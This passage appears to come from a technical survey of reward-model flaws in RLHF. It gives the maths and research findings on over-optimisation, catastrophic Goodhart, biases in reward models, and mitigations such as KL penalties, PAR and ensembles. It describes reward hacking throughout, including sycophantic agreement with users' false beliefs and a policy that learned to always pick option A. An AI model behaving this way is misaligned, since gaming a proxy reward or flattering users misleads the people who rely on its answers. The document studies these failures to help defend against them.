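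### How the loss favours pairs that are far apart

Write Δr for the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to Δr is −(1 − σ(Δr)). The quantity 1 − σ(Δr) is the prediction error, the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong choice. Since Δr = w · (h⁺ − h⁻), the chain rule gives the gradient for the reward head:

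∇_w loss = −(1 − σ(Δr)) · (h⁺ − h⁻)

The size of the gradient is therefore

‖∇_w loss‖ = (1 − σ(Δr)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) call the second factor the representation distance. It does not depend on whether the reward model ranked the pair correctly.

The gradient for the body of the network is −(1 − σ(Δr)) · (J⁺ − J⁻)ᵀw, where J⁺ and J⁻ hold the derivatives of the two embeddings with respect to the network's parameters. If responses with similar embeddings also have similar derivatives, this gradient is at most a constant times the prediction error times the representation distance. The product of error and distance is therefore exact for the head but only an upper limit, up to that constant, for the body. Xie and colleagues checked this relationship by grouping pairs with nearly equal prediction error, and found that the gradient of the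 whole network rose with distance within each group.

In some preference pairs, the preferred response refuses a harmful request and the rejected response complies, so the texts have little in common. In others, the responses are two almost identical pieces of code, one of which contains a logical error. Suppose that the embeddings lie 10 units apart for a refusal pair and 1 unit apart for a code pair, and that the reward model ranks both pairs wrongly by one point. The prediction error is 0.73 for each pair, but the size of the reward head's gradient is that error multiplied by the distance between the embeddings, which gives 7.3 for the refusal pair and 0.73 for the code pair. Even when the model ranks the refusal pair correctly by one point, that pair's gradient is 2.7, more than three times that of the code pair, which the model still ranks wrongly.

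The imbalance in the scores is greater still. A step of size η on the head changes a pair's own score gap by

η · (1 − σ(Δr)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖²

At equal error, the refusal pair's gap therefore moves a hundred times as far as the code pair's.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled preference pairs, the reasoning category had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Smaller gradients mainly make the reward model learn more slowly from these pairs. With unlimited training it might rank the close pairs correctly, but developers often train reward models for only one or two passes over the data.

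Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

(running average of the distance) / (distance of this pair + a small constant)

Training treats this weight as a constant when computing gradients. Close pairs receive a weight above 1 and distant pairs a weight below 1, so the size of the head's gradient depends almost entirely on the prediction error. The running average keeps the weights near 1 as the embeddings grow during training. Without it, average accuracy in one setting fell from 73.6% to 67.8%.

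The researchers trained two small models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Starting model | Training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
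| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

Most of the gain came from reasoning, while accuracy on difficult chat pairs barely changed. The Llama model trained on Skywork lost about two points on ordinary chat and one on safety. When the Gemma model trained with NormBT on Unified-Feedback disagreed with its standard counterpart, NormBT's advantage was clearest on pairs with small distances, as expected from the gradient formula.

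In best-of-N sampling with up to 402 responses, proxy reward models trained with NormBT also selected responses with higher gold scores than proxies trained with the standard loss did. But the gold reward model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset and the proxies on a sample of it, so this test would miss any bias they shared.

These experiments show that the loss gives too little weight to subtle pairs. They are weaker evidence that it makes the reward model favour surface features, because a large distance between embeddings can reflect something important, such as whether a response helps with a crime. RM-Bench tests this more directly because its hard setting gives the wrong answer the more elaborate style. NormBT raised accuracy there from 29.5% to 32.5%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the preference for elaborate answers evidently has some other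 cause.

### The spread of embedding norms

Preference training also changes the distances themselves. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, leave out the constant b and split the score into three factors:

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

Here ψ is the angle between the reward head and the embedding. The norm of the head starts near 1 under the usual random initialisation, and in the experiments it was still near 1 after training. The loss keeps falling as score gaps widen. Since the head's norm barely changes, training has to widen the gaps through the embeddings, either by turning the differences between preferred and rejected embeddings toward the head w or by making those differences longer. Over one pass through the data, the average distance between preferred and rejected embeddings grew steadily, and the distances became more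 spread out, with a long tail of extreme pairs.

The norm of an embedding scales the score. If two embeddings point in the same direction and one is 10% longer, its score is 10% further from zero, although nothing in the direction justifies the difference. Hong and colleagues argue that excessive spread in the norms is the main cause of overfitting in reward models. The range of norms also shifted when the prompts, or the models that wrote the responses, were new to the reward model.

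They added a penalty that keeps the sum of the rewards in each training batch close to zero. This narrowed the spread of norms and improved agreement with a gold reward model on unfamiliar prompts and responses. In a test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained on the penalised reward wrote 40% shorter answers and had a 7% higher win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. A less dispersed reward model thus seems to encourage less padding, although the penalty may also work in ways that don't involve the norms. When Xie and colleagues tried the same penalty on their Gemma model, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed at 72.2%.

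### What the starting model contributes

When comparisons leave the reward undetermined, it can depend on the language model from which training started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to 54 versions of a question such as what the greatest thing ever is, half of which asked about the worst thing instead.

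The researchers then looked up the ranks of words from a list psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". For prompts about good things, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about bad things. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

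The same split appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assign to these words before any reward modelling. To compare the two families, Christian and colleagues calculated the implicit reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama one, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. They weighted it by how likely each token was, so that tokens neither model would produce did not dominate. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to widen with size.

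The public reward models differ in training as well as in base model, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. When the models were trained on about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, the difference in values between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant without closing. Gemma's reward model moved toward agency words and Llama's toward communion words.

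More data narrowed the difference further. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a separate dataset, it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs to bring Gemma and Llama close together, and the choice of dataset mattered little. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned toward communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The difference between Gemma and Llama was also large in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

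Preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is not an error in the way that preferring a longer wrong answer is. The experiment matters here because two reward models trained on the same comparisons still differed systematically on a question those comparisons probably did little to settle. However, one-word answers are a narrow test, and the controlled runs used small models and trained only a limited set of added weights. Training all the weights might move a reward model further from its starting point.

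Research on prefix bias suggests that bias comes from the training data instead. For *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on posts from online forums, using upvotes as preferences. Unlike classic reward models, these read two responses together and score the comparison. The researchers then added a short phrase such as "I am a woman." to the beginning of a response and measured how the preference changed.

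A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice scored a response higher with "I am a woman." than without it 98.8% of the time. It scored responses with that phrase above those with "I am a man." about 90% of the time. Its accuracy, normally 79%, fell by 18 points when "I am a woman." appeared only on the worse response. "I am black." on the worse response lowered accuracy by 15 points.

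Kumar and colleagues tested seven starting models, each of which had different biases before preference training. Flan-T5-Large, for example, had a strong bias towards "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B had the opposite bias. After training on the forum data, all the models had similar biases, ranking "woman" above "man" and "black" above the other racial terms. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data.

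Some of the effect may have little to do with gender or race. On the forum data, which people wrote, responses with any of these phrases usually scored higher than responses with none. On a dataset of machine-written responses, those without a phrase generally scored higher. The reward models may partly have learned whether a response sounds like a person, though this can't explain why "woman" scored higher than "man" so consistently.

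The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Preference data plausibly override the starting model's biases on features that vary a lot in the training pairs, such as first-person remarks in forum posts, and leave its biases mostly unchanged on features that the pairs seldom test. Neither experiment tested this directly. If so, changing the data would help most with biases learned from the data, while correcting those inherited from the starting model would require new comparisons designed to expose them.

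### When a network learns the relevant feature

A reward model can also fail to learn the feature that matters. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study this in a model simple enough for proofs. Each input x, which stands for a prompt and response, is a list of d independent normally distributed numbers. The true reward depends on a single hidden direction θ:

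true reward = g(θ · x)

The reward model is a two-layer network that learns from noisy scores instead of comparisons. The first layer corresponds to the body and contains many neurons, each of which responds to one direction. These directions start out random, so in high dimensions almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to θ. Training weights each sample by exp(y/β₁), where y is its noisy score and β₁ is a temperature. A low β₁ concentrates training on the highest scores, just as a low β concentrates a policy on them. Once the first layer has learned its directions, training freezes it and fits the second layer, which corresponds to the reward head.

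Higuchi and colleagues prove that if β₁ is above a fixed threshold, a constant fraction of the neurons turn toward θ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples they need before this alignment becomes noticeable is at most proportional to

β₁^(2(I − 1)) · d^max(p − 1, 1)

The generative exponent p measures how hard the direction is to find. When p is 1 or 2, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to d, and when p is 3 it grows with d². I is the lowest power of the reward function that makes the direction as easy to find as p allows. If I is greater than 1, raising the temperature β₁ weakens the signal and slows learning. If β₁ is too low, training may concentrate on a few misleading samples with high scores before the network has found the relevant feature. The minimum β₁ needed to avoid this does not grow with d, so larger inputs do not require a higher temperature.

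In the analysis, the head (the second layer) can only combine the directions that the body (the first layer) has found. Any misalignment left in those directions adds to the bound on how much true reward the policy loses. That part of the bound increases as the policy optimises harder, and collecting more data for the second layer alone does not remove it. The analysis contains no second feature that competes with θ, so it cannot predict which spurious feature a reward model would learn instead.

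## How policy optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward

A bias that barely shows in a reward model's scores can dominate the policy trained on them. Take two responses to the same prompt and divide the optimal policy's probability for one by its probability for the other. Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π_opt(y₁|x) / π_opt(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β)

If two responses are equally good but the reward model scores the first higher by an error e, optimisation multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(e/β).

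A reward model that fitted the Skywork pairs exactly would give lists a bonus of 0.64 points. This bonus multiplies the policy's odds of using a list by 1.9 at β = 1, and by 1.9 to the tenth power, or about 600, at β = 0.1. At the lower β, a policy that used lists in 10% of its responses before optimisation would use them in more than 98% afterwards. Even a 53–47 split among annotators in favour of a feature, which gives a bonus of 0.12 points, would raise the feature's frequency from 50% of responses to 77% at β = 0.1.

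These figures apply to responses that differ only in the feature in question. Real responses differ in many ways at once, so how optimisation changes a feature's frequency also depends on the other features that occur with it.

### What the policy drifts toward

Let g(x, y) be any feature of a response, such as its length. On the path of optimal policies, the log-probability of each response changes with 1/β at a rate equal to its advantage. Summing over responses gives the rate at which the mean of the feature changes:

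d E_π[g] / d(1/β) = E_π[g · A] = Cov_π(g, r)

As optimisation gets stronger, the policy shifts toward any feature that covaries with the proxy reward among the responses it currently produces. The formula has no separate term for whether the reward model rewards the feature itself. In the example with four responses, the proxy adds 0.6 points per unit of confidence, yet mean confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.50 at β = 1 because the most confident response is also bad and short, so its total score is low.

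Because the covariance depends on the current policy, the drift can change direction. Mean quality in the same example peaks when β is about 0.67. By then, the probability of the worst response, C, has fallen from 25% to 5%. Most of the remaining variation is among A, B and D, and the best of these, A, has the lowest proxy reward of the three. The covariance between quality and the proxy reward therefore turns negative, although the reward model hasn't changed.

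Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, until the policy starts producing kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's data. The share of advantages with the wrong sign can grow during training, and some policies end up repeating one phrase or theme.

Writing the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error splits the drift in two:

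Cov(g, proxy) = Cov(g, true reward) + Cov(g, error)

A feature can therefore spread because the reward model overrates responses that have it, or because better responses happen to have it.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's belief even when the belief is false. It often increases after preference training, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which this happens. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's responses to a prompt agree with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the others. Optimisation then changes the share that agree by

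p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)/Z(x)

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. If the reference policy almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify. When optimisation is weak, the condition m₁ > m₀ reduces to agreeing responses having a higher mean reward than the others.

Strong optimisation can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of the agreeing responses score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. At β = 1, m₁ is about 1.2 and m₀ about 1.6, so agreement falls. At β = 0.5, they are about 5.0 and 2.7, so agreement rises, because a few very high scores now dominate the average. Best-of-N sampling has a similar condition, but weights each response by its reward percentile raised to the power N − 1, so a larger N also shifts selection toward the highest scores.

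Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the annotators. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model fits them perfectly, agreeing responses have the higher mean reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction is positive. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower mean reward. Suppose annotators prefer an agreeing response to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer it to a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. The average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak optimisation reduces agreement. With an imperfect reward model, the annotators' average preference for agreement has to exceed a margin that grows with the model's error.

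To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on these prompts as N grew, and less common on the rest. The gap in average score predicted the direction of the change, even though the responses used to measure the gap came from a different model.

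On most prompts, then, optimisation favoured truthful responses. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how strongly optimisation favours sycophantic responses on the remaining prompts. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised starting point. This fits the theory, but a single comparison can't show that the reward gap caused the increase.

The paper also derives a minimal correction. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, it finds the one closest in KL to the ordinary optimal policy. Training reaches this policy if the reward model subtracts a penalty from every agreeing response to a prompt with a false belief:

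λ(x) = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

The penalty shifts the balance between the groups without changing the relative odds within each group. The size needed depends on β. In the example with rare high scores, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but the formula gives 0.31 at β = 0.5 and 1.58 at β = 0.2, so a penalty tuned under weaker optimisation (higher β) would be too small under stronger optimisation (lower β).

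Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, although they cite earlier best-of-N experiments in which subtracting a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To apply it, developers would need to know which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. Any program that detects agreement makes mistakes, and optimisation can exploit those mistakes just as it exploits the reward model's. The penalty also does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the reference policy.

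### How true quality rises and then falls

The first careful measurements of over-optimisation came from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold reward with two curves:

best-of-N: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

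The researchers found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them. The second has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right at the very start of training. But they chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed in reinforcement learning, so increasing the reward model's size mainly made the decline in gold reward later and weaker. Reward models of every size remained close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

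Random noise in the scores cannot explain the decline. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

points of true reward. This fraction is always positive, so noise makes optimisation less efficient but never harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to changes in the responses themselves. For example, longer answers may be consistently better in the training data, and the reward model then continues to reward length in answers that are already too long.

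In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two, the researchers left the penalty out of their other runs. PPO itself also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though the researchers did not know why.

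The later paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Smaller models, and models held to a smaller KL, relied more on simple features such as length.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. The theory from Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats. In their experiments, peak gold reward followed the predicted trend even when noise changed a third of the labels. However, they tested only best-of-N and reweighted samples, and reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently.

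Some recent training recipes with rule-based rewards have dropped the KL penalty, according to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change in the response changes the score a lot. In one run with a language model as judge, the true reward collapsed just as the policy's gradient grew. Penalising large gradients worked better than a KL penalty on both preference and mathematics tasks.

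### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also fail in a way that better tuning would not fix. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy reward has a heavy-tailed distribution under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. A heavy tail means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

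The construction is simple. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of responses that score above it to c/t. These responses alone contribute at least c points to the average reward. The cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

Suppose a response from the reference policy has a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and the optimised policy raises that probability to 10/t, which adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward. With t = 1,000, the optimised policy produces such a response 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. If the probability of a high reward under the reference policy instead falls as exp(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats at either threshold. With light tails, a limit on KL therefore also limits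 the average proxy reward.

If the true reward has a light tail and the errors have a heavy one, the policy in this construction gains almost nothing in true reward. It behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output that the reward model vastly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Capping the reward rules them out, though it can distort tasks where extreme outcomes matter.

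The paper's reassuring result needs stronger conditions. If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Without independence, the result can fail. Suppose that true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and that the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on middling ones, with errors averaging zero at every level of quality. Selecting for extremely high scores then picks out middling responses, because only they can receive a large positive error, and mean quality returns to its initial value.

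Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of real reward models by scoring 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal, so the tail appeared light. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so heavier tails may exist elsewhere.

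If the tails are light, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured probably has a different cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. A bias toward length or agreement can create this kind of dependence.

### False positives in process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the finished response. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that these models often approve plausible but wrong steps. On a benchmark of labelled steps, Qwen-PRM-7B recognised 95% of the correct steps but only 31% of the incorrect ones. The training data help to explain this. In PRM800K, a common dataset, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the complete solutions are, because a single mistake makes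 a solution wrong. A model trained to label each step separately can do well on such data by approving too many steps.

Overrating and underrating have different effects on best-of-N. Suppose a share p of the policy's responses are correct, and the reward model approves every correct response but also approves a share α of the incorrect ones. As N grows, best-of-N amounts to picking at random from the approved responses, and the probability of a correct one approaches

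p / [p + (1 − p)α]

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.2, accuracy never exceeds 83%, however many responses the policy samples. If the reward model instead rejects half the correct responses and approves no incorrect ones, accuracy still approaches 100%, but the search takes longer.

This contrast is clearest when the reward model makes only one type of error. If it rejects half the correct responses and also approves 20% of the incorrect ones, the ceiling drops from 83% to 71%, because a smaller share of the approved responses are correct. Rejecting correct responses is therefore harmless in the long run only if the model approves no incorrect ones.

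Agrawal and colleagues' training method, PRISM, compares a correct and an incorrect step that follow the same partial solution, and applies a Bradley–Terry loss to the pair. Good incorrect steps are scarce, so PRISM also takes later steps from the same solution and treats them as wrong at the current point. For example, a correct final answer isn't a valid next step if the working before it is missing. This increased the training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 without new human labels. The share of incorrect steps that were approved fell from 69% to 47%, and accuracy with best-of-N improved by up to 33%. Policy optimisation can still exploit the incorrect steps that pass.

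### Features that come with quality

Even if the reward model had no biases, a feature would still drift if it covaried with the true reward. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied policies whose better responses also tended to contain an unrelated and unwanted trait. They scored the responses with outside reward models that preferred responses without the trait when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-N sampling still made the trait more common as N increased.

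Suppose responses with the trait are one point better on average, and the reward model deducts 0.2 points for the trait itself, so they still score 0.8 points higher. If scores vary little within each group, the odds that a response has the trait roughly double at β = 1 and rise about 3,000-fold at β = 0.1. A test that compares otherwise identical responses would reveal no problem with this reward model.

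The outcome depends on how often the policy writes equally good responses that lack the trait. Such a response would score 0.2 points higher, so sufficiently strong optimisation would favour it. But if the policy almost never writes one, training has nothing better to reinforce. In related experiments with reward models trained on the policy's own responses, a weak link between trait and quality was enough for amplification, but a negligible one was not. Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately, and it is not known how often ordinary training produces one as strong.

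A policy can learn the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct on every training example. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used GRPO to train language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on new problems with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, which is roughly chance. When the answers were also shuffled during training, it got about 67% right.

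The covariance formula treats each prompt separately, and choosing A was correct for every training prompt. The error appeared on other prompts because the same parameters produce all the answers, and always choosing A earned as much reward in training as solving the problems. Some models could still do the mathematics. For example, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right solution but then selected the wrong option on about two-thirds of the test problems, according to a language model that judged the reasoning. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn the shortcut, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did. After 200 more training steps on shuffled problems, some models recovered almost completely, while others still favoured A on unrelated questions.

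## Methods that restrain optimisation: KL penalties, reward scaling and pessimism

Most standard defences against reward hacking limit how far the policy can optimise for the reward model's preferences, without correcting those preferences. KL penalties and early stopping do only this. Capping the reward also changes the gaps between scores, and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can change which response ranks first. But the new ranking favours responses that resemble the reward model's training data, so it removes a bias only if the reward model did not learn that bias from the data.

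### KL penalties and early stopping

PPO training usually applies the KL penalty to each token by subtracting β · log(π/π_ref) from its reward. The penalty grows as the policy raises a token's probability above the reference model's. This slows the policy's movement away from the reference model, and Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping.

Restraining optimisation can still help a lot once a policy has passed its peak performance. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the policy's win rate.

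The KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which may be far from the reward model's training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used a dialogue dataset in which annotators compared responses written by a 52-billion-parameter model, but their policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Staying close to that policy does not guarantee that the reward model has seen similar responses. The penalty also applies equally to changes that improve responses.

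The proxy reward alone is a poor signal for when to stop training early. Constrained PPO uses experiments to find the proxy reward at which over-optimisation begins, then keeps the policy's proxy reward below that threshold. When Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, the proxy reward stayed near the threshold but the gold reward kept changing. Many policies share the same average proxy reward, so the policy can still change while that average stays constant.

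### Bounded rewards

A developer can also limit the reward itself. Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with a response y_ref from the reference policy:

new reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

PAR's reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a response beats the reference response, so it always lies between 0 and 1. By default, PAR averages this probability over ten reference responses. PAR's reward always rises with the original reward, so it changes the gaps between scores but not their order, and best-of-N would select the same responses.

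In the example with four responses, suppose the reference response scores 2.05, the initial average. Near zero, PAR's curve is almost a straight line with a slope of one quarter, so the rewards shrink to about a quarter of their size and the angle to the true reward barely changes, from 58 to 59 degrees. If the reference response scores 0 instead, all four responses lie on the flatter part of the curve. The best response, A, then has a slightly positive advantage, and the angle falls to 51 degrees. But B still ranks first, so the policy converges on B if optimisation continues. Early in training, PAR therefore does little more than shrink the policy's updates. It changes their direction somewhat once the policy's scores have risen well above the reference.

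Fu and colleagues compared several transformations after one pass through the training prompts. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Standardised with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 |
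| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Rescaled with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Log of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Min-max rescaling subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, so it leaves the direction of optimisation unchanged, yet it did almost as well as PAR. Standardising is the same kind of operation, but it gives the rewards a wider spread, which makes the fixed KL penalty relatively weaker. Most of the gain in this test therefore seems to come from shrinking the reward relative to the KL penalty. Clipping bounds the reward but still failed, presumably because its limits rise with the running mean.

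Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, the network PPO uses to estimate expected rewards. Very large rewards make the critic's task harder and its errors larger. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the discounted return to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With the γ of 0.999 used in their experiments, this limit is one million, which is too loose to establish stability, so the evidence for stability comes from the experiments.

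Those experiments are fairly convincing evidence that PAR can prevent collapse. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy, the win rate under the original reward fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, while training with PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse under either reward. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would also cancel much of the shrinking. PAR had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main practical advantage is that the policy stays near its peak for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops.

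### Ensembles

An ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores. With k members, common choices are:

mean: (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

worst case: min(r₁, …, r_k)

variance-weighted: mean − α · variance of r₁, …, r_k

The worst case and the variance-weighted score lower the reward when ensemble members disagree. The members' rewards are comparable only if they share a zero point, but the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a constant per prompt undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

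An ensemble can change how responses are ranked. Suppose a second reward model in the four-response example adds only 0.2 points per unit of length, while the first adds 0.8. The worst-case scores are 2.0 for A, 1.4 for B, 1.2 for C and 1.8 for D. A, the best response, now ranks first, and the policy converges on it. If both models add 0.8 points, however, every way of combining them gives the original ranking. Both models also give the same bonus for confidence, so the ensemble keeps that bias whether or not their length bonuses differ.

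Each member of a reward model ensemble gives a score equal to true reward + b + e_m, where b is an error common to all members and e_m is the member's own. Averaging k members divides the variance of independent errors by k but leaves b unchanged. The variance between members depends only on the e_m, not on b. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise proves that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is optimal for the biased mean reward.

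Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much of the error is shared between reward models. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data, but when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

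Ensembles were useful because their reward models disagreed. On a summarisation task, best-of-N sampling with a single reward model of the largest size had an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Ensembles of five models reached 87.3% when the models shared a pretraining seed and 90% when their pretraining seeds differed. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Using PaLM 2 as the judge instead revealed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

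The researchers then looked for changes in style that the ensemble had failed to prevent. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% for policies trained against three of the five ensemble members, and for those trained against the full ensemble. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

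The ensemble members all extrapolated in the same way, so disagreement between them did not reveal these errors. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* had reached a more favourable conclusion, but it used labels from a gold reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences.

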